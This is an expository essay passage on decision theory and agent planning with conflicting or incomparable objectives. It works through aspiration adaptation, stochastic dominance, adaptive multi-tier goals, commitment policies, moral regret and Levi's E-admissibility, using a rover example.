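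In Selten's theory, the retreat variable doesn't have to be the least urgent objective, and both the retreat variable and the urgency order can differ from one point on the grid to another. The operators might put the core first until it reaches 30 centimetres and coverage first after that. An urgent objective therefore doesn't need strict priority over the others. *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011) describes a house hunter who wants the biggest home possible, finds it out of reach, and settles for a smaller one in a better location.

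### Running a monopoly

Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, tested the theory on 63 people. Each ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods and tried to earn as much as possible in total. They knew which variables affected which others, in what direction, and where there were delays, but not the numbers they needed to calculate the best strategy.

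In each period, the participants chose one or more short-term goals, such as current profit, quality or brand awareness, and set an aspiration level for each. The computer had the full model, so it could show them whether their levels were feasible and whether any could be raised. Selten compares this to a company's top managers asking their departments what they can deliver.

In 92% of cases, participants ended a period with more than one goal. They adjusted the levels of these goals largely as the theory predicts. Participants earned more when their goals reflected how the market worked, which meant controlling profit, quality and brand awareness together. The most successful participant did this in every period and earned over 94% of the highest possible profit. Participants who kept the same goals for longer also earned more. These are correlations, and someone who understood the market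 well would probably choose better goals and have less reason to change them.

The same three researchers reported in 2008, in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, that many participants reached a point where their aspiration levels hardly changed from one period to the next. Some of them then broke the theory's rules to look for a more profitable point. Under the theory, a person stops when no level can rise, but these participants had profit as an overall aim and could see that they might do better elsewhere.

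In a second experiment, 68 economics students ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Selten's *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung* reports how often their choices matched three predictions. The last column gives the share of all possible moves that would have counted as a match.

| Current levels | Prediction | Matches | Possible moves that match |
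|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible, and at least one can rise | Raise exactly one level | 80% | 13% |
| Not feasible | Lower exactly one level | 77% | 13% |
| Feasible, but none can rise | Go on to the next period | 86% | 6% |

These are good results for such specific predictions. Whether the method helps people decide well is less clear. Another 68 students set the institution's investments and borrowing directly, without stating goals. Among those who set goals, 51% went bankrupt, compared with 44% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The goal-setters who survived earned more than the other survivors, but that comparison excludes the roughly half of participants who went bankrupt. Selten concludes in his lecture that setting goals leads to better results than reacting to recent feedback, but these figures don't support a claim that strong.

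The software also asked the goal-setters for aspiration levels, so neither experiment shows that people would think in these terms without prompting. Rosenfeld and Kraus provide some evidence that they would. In their study, nearly 70 people described how they would solve two optimization problems, and nearly 100 others wrote programs to solve them. The vast majority used key elements of the theory, even though they could have used methods that find the best solution.

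### The same rules from a different start

Suppose the operators had started with a lower target for the core, say 20 centimetres and 80%. That takes 6 units of energy, so they can raise the core to 30 centimetres, which uses up the rest. They stop at 30 centimetres and 80%. When they started from 40 centimetres and 80%, they ended with 50 centimetres and 40%. The battery, the urgency order and the retreat variable were the same both times, so the results differed only because the starting levels did.

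This looks like a serious flaw. In repeated decisions, an agent can begin with the levels from the last period, as the operators did, but then an accident of history may determine what it gets. The theory doesn't specify where the first levels come from.

Selten points out that an agent with a utility function would have to check whether one end point is better than the other. An agent without one stops as soon as it reaches a feasible point that it cannot improve, and both of the rover's end points qualify. If the operators cannot compare the two plans, they have no grounds for calling either one a mistake.

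The reply fails if operators can compare the two plans. When they see both side by side, they may clearly prefer the longer core, in which case the procedure has missed a judgement they could easily have made. They can guard against this by running the procedure from several starting points and looking at all the results before they choose.

Selten also has a more general argument for doing without utility functions. They require consistent preferences, which he argues people cannot have because checking a large body of preference judgements for consistency is NP-complete. This doesn't follow, because NP-complete problems can be easy in practice, as the knapsack problem often is, and people could have consistent preferences without being able to prove it. A better argument for Selten's procedure is that it lets the operators act even if they don't know how to compare the core with the photograph.

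### Putting a price on each concession

Some objectives have no lower level to fall back on, but the agent can replace them with something similar. Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, give the example of buying bread and ice cream at a supermarket. If that is impossible, the user accepts these changes, each with a penalty:

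- Buy the bread at the nearest local bakery: 5.
- Buy the ice cream at the nearest shop: 7.
- Leave out the ice cream: 12.

The program looks for the route with the lowest total of

distance travelled + λ × penalties,

where λ (lambda) says how much extra distance is worth travelling to avoid one penalty point. Keyder and Geffner's translation had only one price for missing an objective, whereas this method has a lower price for a near miss.

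Suppose the supermarket has run out of ice cream. Going to the other shop adds the length of the detour plus a penalty of 7λ, while leaving out the ice cream adds 12λ. Substitution is better if the detour is shorter than 5λ. With distances in kilometres and λ = 1, a 4-kilometre detour is worthwhile, because 4 + 7 is less than 12, but a 6-kilometre detour is not. If λ = 2, the limit rises to 10 kilometres.

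The list sets no penalty for leaving out the bread, so if the shopper can reach neither the supermarket nor the bakery, the program reports that the task is impossible, even if ice cream is available next door. Users who would rather have part of their shopping than none need to set a penalty for every item they could do without.

Penalties require the common scale that Selten's procedure avoids, but they let the agent compare combinations of concessions. Buying both items elsewhere has a penalty of 5 + 7 = 12, the same as for buying bread at the supermarket and leaving out the ice cream. Because the penalties are equal, the program chooses whichever route is shorter. A user who would much rather come home with both items should set a higher penalty for leaving one out.

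Kamale and colleagues want the robot to relax a task only when it has to, so they give the original task a penalty of zero. But the formula also includes distance. Even if the supermarket has everything, the plan with the lowest total will use the bakery for bread if that shortens the trip by more than 5λ. To make concessions only when necessary, an agent has to check first whether it can complete the original task, and consider the substitutes only if it can't.

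The choice of λ matters just as much. Kamale and colleagues set it to 1 in all their case studies. One uses a New York City road network with 378,040 points, where routes total tens of thousands of units and the penalties are only 3 and 5. A robot there would accept a substitute to avoid a tiny detour, so the user's preferences barely affect the route.

Their program speeds up the search by estimating how much of the task remains, but this can lead it to a worse route. On the most complex New York task with substitutes, it took 270 seconds, compared with 2,957 for a search without the estimate, but the total cost was 21% higher. In a smaller test with two missing locations, the robot could skip one for a penalty and replace the other with either of two substitutes. In one of the two scenarios, the program chose an option with a higher penalty than necessary.

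## What if the agent does not know what it will be able to achieve?

Up to now, the rover has usually known what each task would take. Suppose instead that the way to the crater rim crosses a patch of sand. There is a 60% chance that the sand is firm, in which case the drive takes 7 units as before. If the sand is soft, the rover gets stuck and drains its battery without reaching the rim. The other tasks are as reliable as before, and the rover still starts with 10 units.

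The rover can now be certain of {B, C, D}, but its best chance of {A, C} is 60%. The operators could choose a level of confidence and count a set as attainable if some plan achieves it at least that often. The methods for finding conflicts would still work, because a plan that achieves a set achieves each of its subsets at least as often. At 60% or less, the minimal conflicts are the same as before. Above 60%, {A} becomes a conflict by itself, and {B, C, D} is the only maximal attainable set.

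A cut-off like this is crude, though, because operators who insist on 61% rule out the rim however much they want it. To do better, they have to compare whole plans, including what each plan leaves them with if it fails.

### Why the top task may not be the one to pursue

With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the rim is worth more than the other three tasks combined, so the rover should go there if it is sure to arrive. The sand makes its arrival uncertain, so the weights alone don't determine where it should go.

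| Plan | Firm sand (60%) | Soft sand (40%) | Expected total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the rim, then photograph | {A, C} | nothing | 6.0 |
| Photograph, then drive to the rim | {A, C} | {C} | 6.8 |
| Stay | {B, C, D} | {B, C, D} | 7.0 |

The rover should stay, although the rim is still the task that matters most. It should set out only if the chance of firm sand is above 62.5%. (An agent that gave the rim strict priority would set out at any odds.)

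If the weight of the rim rises from 8 to 9, photographing and then driving scores 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 2 = 7.4, so the rover should go. But the weights 9, 4, 2, 1 put all 16 combinations of the four tasks in the same order as 8, 4, 2, 1. Even a complete ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough for the operators to decide whether to take this gamble. They also need to know how much better one outcome is than another.

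### What a ranking can settle by itself

The operators don't need weights to see that the rover should take the photograph before it drives. The chance of reaching the rim is the same either way, and they will still have the photograph if the rover gets stuck. This is a case of stochastic dominance, which Tarsney used to look for a threshold of acceptable risk. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) checks for dominance by listing the possible outcomes from worst to best as *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>M</sub> and comparing each plan's *S*<sub>i</sub>, its probability of getting *z*<sub>i</sub> or something better. One plan dominates another if its *S*<sub>i</sub> is never lower and is higher for at least one *i*.

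If a plan dominates another, it has the higher expected utility whatever numbers the operators attach to the outcomes, as long as better outcomes get higher numbers. To see why, write the expected utility as

*u*(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + Σ (*u*(*z*<sub>i</sub>) − *u*(*z*<sub>i−1</sub>)) *S*<sub>i</sub>, summed from *i* = 2 to M.

Each bracket is positive, so raising any *S*<sub>i</sub> raises the total. If neither plan dominates, each has a higher *S*<sub>i</sub> than the other for some *i*, and the operators could give either plan the higher total by making the utility gap large enough where that plan's *S*<sub>i</sub> is higher.

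Suppose the operators rank {A, C} first, then {B, C, D}, then {C}, then nothing, and that the photograph also shows whether the sand is firm. After taking it, the rover has 7 units left, enough for either the rim or both the core and the data relay. This makes a fourth plan possible.

| Plan | Chance of {A, C} | {B, C, D} or better | {C} or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, then photograph | 60% | 60% | 60% |
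| Photograph, then drive | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Stay | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Photograph, look at the sand, then decide | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The last plan dominates all the others, so the operators can choose it without any weights. If the photograph doesn't show the sand, they have to choose between staying and photographing before the drive. Neither dominates the other, so the ranking doesn't determine which they should choose.

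Further assumptions about utility can decide more cases. According to *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026), first-degree dominance, the kind used here, assumes only that utility increases. Second-degree dominance also assumes that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. This assumption makes sense for money, but it doesn't apply when an agent has only ranked its outcomes, because a ranking has no units.

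### When some outcomes are unranked

Stochastic dominance becomes more complicated when the agent hasn't compared every pair of outcomes. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) gives an example in which Bob has a robot bee with a small battery, which pollinates his tulips, daisies and orchids. The weather and a bird may get in its way. Tulips don't live long, so Bob would most like the bee to pollinate them first and then at least one other type. He would least like it to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing. He ranks two other results between these but hasn't compared them with each other: only tulips, and two types with the tulips not first.

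Rahmani and colleagues describe three ways to compare policies, or rules for what to do in each state:

- Strong order: take every set of outcomes that includes, along with any outcome in it, everything better. The preferred policy must be at least as likely to end in each such set.
- Weak order: compare only the chances of getting each particular outcome or something at least as good.
- Weak\* order: compare only the chances of avoiding each particular outcome and everything worse.

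The three orders agree when all the outcomes are ranked. Otherwise, the choice between them can matter a great deal, as a numerical example in the paper shows when applied to the bee.

| Result | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips first, then another type | 0% | 30% |
| Two types, tulips not first | 50% | 20% |
| Only tulips | 30% | 0% |
| Only daisies, only orchids or nothing | 20% | 50% |

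The weak order ranks Y above X because only Y has any chance of the best result. Both policies have a 50% chance of a result at least as good as two types with the tulips not first, and a 30% chance of one at least as good as only tulips. The weak\* order ranks X above Y because X has an 80% chance of avoiding the worst result and Y only 50%, while the other comparisons are equal. Under the strong order, neither policy beats the other.

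Bob's preferences don't change, but the two weaker orders add an attraction to the best result or an aversion to the worst, neither of which he expressed. Only the strong order is safe, meaning that no utility function consistent with his preferences would reverse its rankings. Rahmani and colleagues regard it as conservative because it leaves more policies uncompared.

To find a good policy, their program has to track both which flowers the bee has visited and in what order. It uses a *preference automaton*, a diagram of states in which each event leads from one state to the next. The state records the progress toward each goal, and arrows between groups of states show which results the user prefers. The program combines this diagram with a model of the garden that gives the probabilities of each action's effects. It then looks for a policy for which any change that raises the chance of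 one relevant set of outcomes lowers the chance of another.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent may also face an opponent whose behaviour has no known probabilities. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) uses preference automata for this problem. In its example, drone A has ten rounds to deliver three packages on a five-by-five grid while drone B tries to stop it. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the drone to a neighbouring cell. Drone A would rather deliver package 1 than only package 2 or only package 3, and would rather deliver both 2 and 3 than only one of them. It has no preference between package 1 alone and packages 2 and 3 together. Drone B's preferences are the exact opposite.

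Kulkarni and colleagues look for a *non-dominated almost-sure winning* strategy, one whose worst possible results cannot be improved on, whatever the opponent does. They find it like this:

1. Give rank 0 to every outcome that no other outcome beats. Set those aside, give rank 1 to the unbeaten outcomes among the rest, and continue until every outcome has a rank.
2. Check whether the agent has a strategy that is certain to end at rank 0, however the opponent plays.
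3. If not, check whether it can be certain of rank 1 or better, and so on. Use the strategy for the first rank that it can guarantee.

Such a strategy always exists, since the agent can at worst stop where it is. If both players use one, neither can improve its worst case by switching. The method can also be used to choose where drone A should start. A can guarantee an outcome of rank 0 from some cells, but from others it can't guarantee any delivery because drone B can get to all three packages first.

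The preferences in such an automaton need careful checking. Kulkarni and colleagues build on the definition in Rahmani's paper, which compares two outcomes by the best goals that each one meets. The first outcome is at least as good as the second if each of its best goals is at least as good as some best goal of the second. Delivering only package 1 is therefore at least as good as delivering all three, because both outcomes meet the goal "package 1". The reverse is not true, because one of the best goals met by delivering all three is "packages 2 and 3", which is not at least as good as "package 1". By this definition, drone A would strictly prefer to deliver one package rather than three. The designers could avoid this by adding "all three packages" as a separate, top-ranked goal.

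A larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only the worst case. If the rover can't see the state of the sand, it stays under this approach even when the chance of firm sand is 99%. If the photograph shows the state of the sand, always staying has the same worst result, {B, C, D}, as deciding after seeing the photograph. The approach therefore doesn't distinguish between these two options, although the second is clearly better.

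### Moving up when circumstances allow

A method by De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, fills this gap. The agent has a list of increasingly demanding objectives, or *tiers*, and anything that meets a higher tier also meets all the lower ones. At every moment, each tier is in one of three conditions. It is *enforceable* if the agent can achieve it whatever happens, *pending* if the agent can achieve it only with some luck or cooperation, and *unsatisfiable* if it is out of reach whatever happens. An *adaptive strategy* does the following at every step:

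1. It guarantees the highest tier that is currently enforceable.
2. Among the ways of doing that, it chooses one that keeps the highest possible pending tier within reach.
3. If a pending tier becomes enforceable, it guarantees that tier from then on.

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a circular building. The lowest tier is to clean Office D, the next is to clean Lab II as well, and the highest is to clean Lab II before Office D. The labs are behind security gates that the building manager may close at any time, trapping the robot inside. The robot therefore goes through the other offices to reach Office D and cleans it. If the gates are open when it finishes, it then cleans Lab II. A robot pursuing only the lowest tier might stop after Office D, and one aiming straight for the second might get locked in a lab before cleaning Office D.

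The rover's tasks are not nested like this, since the rim and the core draw on the same limited energy. But any ranking of outcomes can be divided into nested tiers of the form "this outcome or a better one". The rover's tiers could be "at least {C}", "at least {B, C, D}" and "{A, C}". If the photograph shows the state of the sand, an adaptive rover takes the photograph first. This keeps the middle tier guaranteed and the top one possible, whereas drilling first would leave only 6 units of energy and rule out the rim.

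De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an adaptive strategy always exists, and the extra work grows only with the square of the number of tiers. Their method never deletes a tier just because the agent cannot guarantee it yet. Removing the far ridge before applying the worst-missed rule was still right, because the rover had to choose among the plans it had that day. But the operators should keep a record of the ridge in case they get a bigger battery.

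A drawback of this approach is that it always puts a guarantee ahead of a chance of something better. The cleaning robot permanently gives up the highest tier by securing Office D first. It would do so even if the manager closed the gates only once in ten years, because the method doesn't use probabilities. An agent that has good estimates of the probabilities, and weights for the outcomes, may reasonably take the risk.

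### Falling back to the next option

Many agent programs use a simpler method, in which the designer lists the alternatives for each situation in advance. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, give the example of Alice, who is deciding what to do on a Saturday afternoon. She would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, then to watch a film at home. Governatori and colleagues write this as a chain and derive four attitudes from it:

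- All three options are *desires*, unless a stronger rule excludes one.
- Her *goal* is the option she likes best, which is to visit John.
- Her *intention* is the best option that she doesn't believe to be impossible. If John is away, she intends to visit her parents.
- Her *social intention* is the best option that is neither impossible, as far as she believes, nor forbidden. If John is at home but under house arrest, and the law bans visitors, her social intention is again to visit her parents.

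If John were away and a quarantine rule barred visitors from her parents' house, Alice's intention would be to visit her parents and her social intention would be to watch the film. Alice, or the designer of a program like her, decides whether to obey the rule. Her goal stays the same, so if John comes back early, the same chain makes visiting him her intention again.

The method is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the number and length of the rules. But Alice moves down the chain only when she believes an option is impossible. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that John is out, that doesn't count as a belief either way, so she still sets off for his house. The chains also don't show which objectives fit into one plan. To use them for the rover, the operators would have to add a rule for each minimal conflict, for example that reaching the rim and taking the photograph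 together make the data relay impossible.

Some agents choose their main goals again as they run. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) describes software agents that do this in a separate step, using rules with different priorities. Other rules determine whether the agent next revises its goals, plans, observes or acts, depending on the circumstances, so the step doesn't run at fixed intervals.

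### When to reconsider

Someone who rethinks everything at every step gets little done, and someone who never rethinks wastes effort on hopeless projects. Bratman, whose theory of intention requires plans that fit together, also held that intentions should be stable but open to revision. Leask describes three policies that Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff defined for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions:

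- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an aim until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent also drops an aim that it believes it can no longer achieve.
- An *open-minded* agent also drops an aim that no longer serves its goals.

A blindly committed rover would go on trying to collect the buried boulder. The other two would leave.

An agent can keep an aim after a plan for achieving it fails. In another part of Leask's example, the rover's wheels slip as it backs up to its collection bin, and a rock falls in by accident. The rover should drop its aim of depositing that rock, because the rock is already in the bin. A second rock falls on the ground. The plan for depositing it has failed, but the rover can still pick it up, so it should keep the aim and make a new plan.

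None of the three policies covers the case where an agent's aim is still possible and still wanted but something better turns up. Leask argues that the agent should switch to the better option, even if it has made progress on the old one. But the agent has to stop and spend time thinking to discover that the new option is better.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how much thinking helps an agent. Their agents operated in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where they scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. *Bold* agents carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, while *cautious* ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

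According to Leask's survey, the best degree of commitment depended on how quickly conditions changed. Agents that dropped impossible aims at once did better in most cases than blindly committed ones. The most effective agents reconsidered only in response to certain kinds of change. For example, the rover might review its plan when the wind has moved the sand, but not whenever the temperature drops.

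Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's general principle is that an agent should stop to think only if the expected improvement in its plan is worth more than the time it takes. Suppose the rover has its photograph, has seen that the sand is firm, and is waiting for better light before it drives to the rim. If the wind has since covered the route with soft sand, the rover will get stuck. If it checks first, it can drill and relay its data instead, which is worth 4 + 1 = 5 points. If the time spent checking is worth 0.2 points, the rover should check when the chance that the route has changed is above 0.2/5, or 4%. It reaches that threshold after about four hours if the chance grows by about one percentage point an hour, or after about 24 minutes if it grows by about ten.

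Leask reports that Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later built agents that made estimates of this kind for themselves. These agents reconsidered more often when the world changed faster. Schut and Wooldridge also varied how much the agents could observe and how predictable their actions were, but the speed of change mattered most. In later work with Simon Parsons, they gave the agent a precalculated policy for reconsidering, which made its actions more effective but used more resources overall. All these experiments used simple simulated worlds. They are good evidence that the right amount of reconsidering depends on how fast things change, but they don't show how often an agent should reconsider in a particular real setting.

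### What remains of a sacrificed claim

After an agent chooses between conflicting objectives, the one it gave up may still matter. Bernard Williams argued that this is true of moral claims, at least. One of his examples was Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus' play can get his fleet to Troy only by sacrificing his daughter Iphigeneia. Fives (2024) explains in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason* that Williams was attacking the view that the defeated claim is cancelled when the conflict ends. On that view, a person who has done what they ought to do has nothing to feel guilty about.

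In his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", Williams compared conflicts between moral claims to conflicts between desires. Someone who finds out that one of two conflicting beliefs is false no longer holds it, but when someone gives up one of two conflicting desires, it may well survive and reappear as regret. Williams thought moral claims are like desires in this way. Agamemnon would have wronged someone whichever way he decided, and regret is a fitting response to that. Guilt can also direct a person towards those they have wronged, who may demand reparation.

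Williams rejected agglomeration because he wanted to keep both claims without concluding that Agamemnon ought to do two things that he can't do together. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams about the nature of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude, and instead makes agglomeration conditional on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Someone who ought to post a letter and ought to buy milk still ought to do both, as long as they can do both.

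What an agent still owes on a losing claim depends on whether the claim was outweighed or cancelled, a distinction that Kahn (2011) discusses in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*. Suppose a teacher has promised to meet a student. If the teacher stops on the way to help an accident victim, the promise is outweighed, and the teacher owes the student an explanation and another appointment. If the student calls beforehand to say the meeting is no longer necessary, the promise is cancelled and the teacher owes nothing.

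Critics reply that regret is not evidence that the defeated reason still exists. Fives points out that one must still explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that has lost. People also feel regret when they have ignored no reason. Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels far worse than any bystander. His reaction is natural and even admirable, but it doesn't show that he broke a duty. Likewise, one could say that Agamemnon should grieve for his daughter whether or not he still had a reason to spare her.

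This reply seems right about regret as a feeling. The duty to make amends is harder to dismiss, because the teacher owes something to the student in particular, but it doesn't prove that the original claim still holds. Governatori and colleagues also describe a chain of obligations in which a driver must not cause damage and, if that fails, must pay compensation. Breaking the first duty triggers the second. A rule of this kind could explain what the teacher owes even if the original claim no longer holds once it is defeated.

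For ordinary objectives, the distinction between outweighed and cancelled is useful however this dispute is resolved. If the rover skips the core to reach the rim, the operators still want the core, so the rover should drill it if it later has enough energy. If another rover has already drilled the same rock and the operators don't need a second core, they can take the task off the list.

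## What if two objectives cannot be compared?

The operators' ranking leaves open whether the rover should reach the crater rim and take the photograph, {A, C}, or complete the three lesser tasks, {B, C, D}. Weights would settle the question, but the operators may be unable to assign them. They may think about both results for a week and still prefer neither. Selten's procedure of stepwise concessions would let them act anyway, but it doesn't explain why they cannot decide. The obvious guess is that the two sets are equally good.

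### Why a missing preference is not a tie

We can test this guess with the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose the rover could improve {A, C} slightly by taking a second photograph on its way to the rim. If {A, C} and {B, C, D} were equally good, the extra photograph would make the rim the better choice. Yet the operators may find the choice as hard as before. In that case neither set is better and the two are not equal, so they are incomparable.

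Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims, so the person would get it if they saved their father. Saving him with counselling is slightly better than saving him without it, but the difference does little to settle whom to save. The same pattern occurs in trivial choices. A person with no preference between bowling and a picnic may still have none when the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents.

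Bales and colleagues also argue that no one can be expected to have complete preferences, because there are infinitely many possible outcomes and a finite mind cannot hold consistent preferences over all of them.

### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

One explanation is that the operators don't know their own ranking, or don't know which set is really better. The small-improvement argument then fails, because if one set is better by more than the value of a photograph, the operators will be just as unsure after the improvement as before it.

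The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, finds it hard to believe that ignorance fully explains such cases. If ignorance were the only obstacle to comparing a career in investment banking with one in interior design, there would always be a precise truth about whether a one-dollar pay rise makes banking the better career, and people would merely be unable to discover it. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, defend comparability on other grounds, arguing that every comparative expression in natural language obeys it. On their view, of any two things that can be good at all, one is at least as good as the other. Some of their arguments assume that anything good is better than anything that is not good, and *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to those arguments.

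A second explanation is that "better" is vague. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but there is no definite answer for some colours in between. One could make "redder" precise in several acceptable ways, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Broome thinks hard choices are like this. {A, C} is better than {B, C, D} on some ways of making "better" precise, and worse on others.

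Broome used to support this view with a *collapsing principle*, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample by Luke Elson. For his holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and he doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France might count as better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without it.

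Chang herself proposes that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Two careers on a par differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value. They can be compared, and parity is the result.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses a *chaining argument* to defend the claim that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Mozart was clearly a better artist than some terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the old argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. If "comparable" is vague, many harmless steps can still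 lead to a false conclusion.

Chang argues that hard choices are not cases of vagueness, because an arbitrary decision can settle a vague question but not a hard choice. If nobody can say whether a man with thinning hair is bald, people can agree to call him bald, and nothing remains to find out. A teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's has not settled how the paintings compare. This seems right about the paintings, but it is less clear that it counts against vagueness. People care which painting is more beautiful and seldom care where baldness begins, so they may be quicker to feel that the question about beauty remains open.

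### Many utility functions at once

The operators can calculate without settling this dispute. If a single utility function is too precise, they can use a set of them and accept only the comparisons that hold under every function.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 when this works. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for finitely many outcomes, take an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, with a slightly stronger form of continuity but without completeness. There is then a set *U* of utility functions such that

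*p* is at least as good as *q* exactly when E<sub>u</sub>(*p*) ≥ E<sub>u</sub>(*q*) for every *u* in *U*,

where E<sub>u</sub> is the expected utility according to *u*. The set can always be *convex*, which means that it includes every weighted average of its members. The agent's preferences are complete exactly when a single function is enough.

Suppose the operators accept weights of 4, 2 and 1 for the core, the photograph and the relay, but will say only that the rim's weight is between 4.5 and 8. Then {B, C, D} is worth 7 and {A, C} is worth between 6.5 and 10, so the two are incomparable. An addition to {A, C} would have to be worth at least 0.5 to make the rim the better choice, and an addition to {B, C, D} would have to be worth at least 3 to make staying the better choice. Adding a second photograph worth 0.1 to either set leaves them incomparable, as in the small-improvement argument.

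Uncertainty can make such a choice easier. With a 60% chance of firm sand, photographing and then driving to the rim scored 6.8 against 7 for staying, even with the rim's weight at 8. Staying is therefore the better choice under every function in the set, although the functions rank the results differently.

The same set of weights can describe two different agents. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* explains a distinction that Levi drew for probabilities, and it applies equally to weights. An agent's probability is *imprecise* if it has an exact value that nobody has fully measured, and *indeterminate* if it has no single value. Asking the agent more questions can narrow an imprecise weight but may not narrow an indeterminate one.

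### Unbeaten, or best on some weighing

When the functions disagree, the operators need a rule for choosing. One rule, *maximality*, allows any option that no other available option beats. Levi proposed a stricter rule in 1974 and developed it in his book *Hard Choices* (1986). His rule allows only *E-admissible* options. An option is E-admissible if it is the best available option under at least one permissible way of weighing the agent's values and probabilities.

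Two objectives and three plans are enough to show the difference. As in the swing-weighting example, the core can be 10 to 50 centimetres long and the photograph can cover 20% to 80% of the outcrop, with each range scored from 0 to 1. Core length has weight *w* and coverage has weight 1 − *w*, and the operators accept any *w* from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Plan | Core | Coverage | Total if *w* = 0.2 | If *w* = 0.5 | If *w* = 0.8 |
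|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 50 cm | 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Photograph | 10 cm | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mixed | 26 cm | 44% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mixed plan does better than drilling when *w* is below 0.4 and better than photographing when *w* is above 0.6. Neither option beats it for every value of *w*, so maximality allows it. But for any *w*, either drilling or photographing scores at least 0.5, so the mixed plan is never the best of the three, and Levi's rule forbids it.

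Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, gives the example of two allies, George and Tony, who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George would most like to stay, and Tony would most like to leave at once. Both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle, but closer to their worst option than to their best. Levi calls such an option *second worst* and concludes that the allies may stay or leave at once, but may not choose the phased withdrawal.

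He treats scores below 0.5 on both the core and coverage as the exact test for ruling out a compromise. Scores that low do rule it out, but a compromise can also fail with one score above 0.5. It is the best of the three plans on some weighing only if its two scores add up to at least 1, so a plan that scores 0.9 on the core and 0.05 on coverage is never the best. A plan with a 34-centimetre core and 56% coverage, which scores 0.6 on both, would qualify.

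This result depends on the weights between the extremes being permissible. If the operators accepted only *w* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.8, even the plan that scores 0.6 on both objectives would not be best under either weight. For this reason, Levi requires the permissible probabilities and the permissible utilities each to form a convex set. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish accept E-admissibility but not this requirement. They proved in 1989 that averaging cannot preserve everything two people agree on if they differ about both probabilities and utilities. Levi replies that one can average the probabilities and the utilities separately.

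Under Levi's rule, an agent cannot determine which plans are allowed by comparing them in pairs. The mixed plan would be allowed if the only alternative were drilling, or if the only alternative were photographing. It is forbidden when all three plans are available, even though neither alternative is better than it. Some theorists consider this inconsistent, but Levi accepts it as a consequence of having more than one permissible weighing.

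Tossing a coin provides another argument for Levi's side. If the operators toss a coin between drilling and photographing, their expected score is 0.5 whatever *w* is, which is higher than the mixed plan's 0.4. Once they can randomize, maximality rules out the mixed plan too. The operators could still reasonably prefer a bit of both to the risk of getting little of one objective, but the scores don't include that preference, so the operators should add a weight for the combination.

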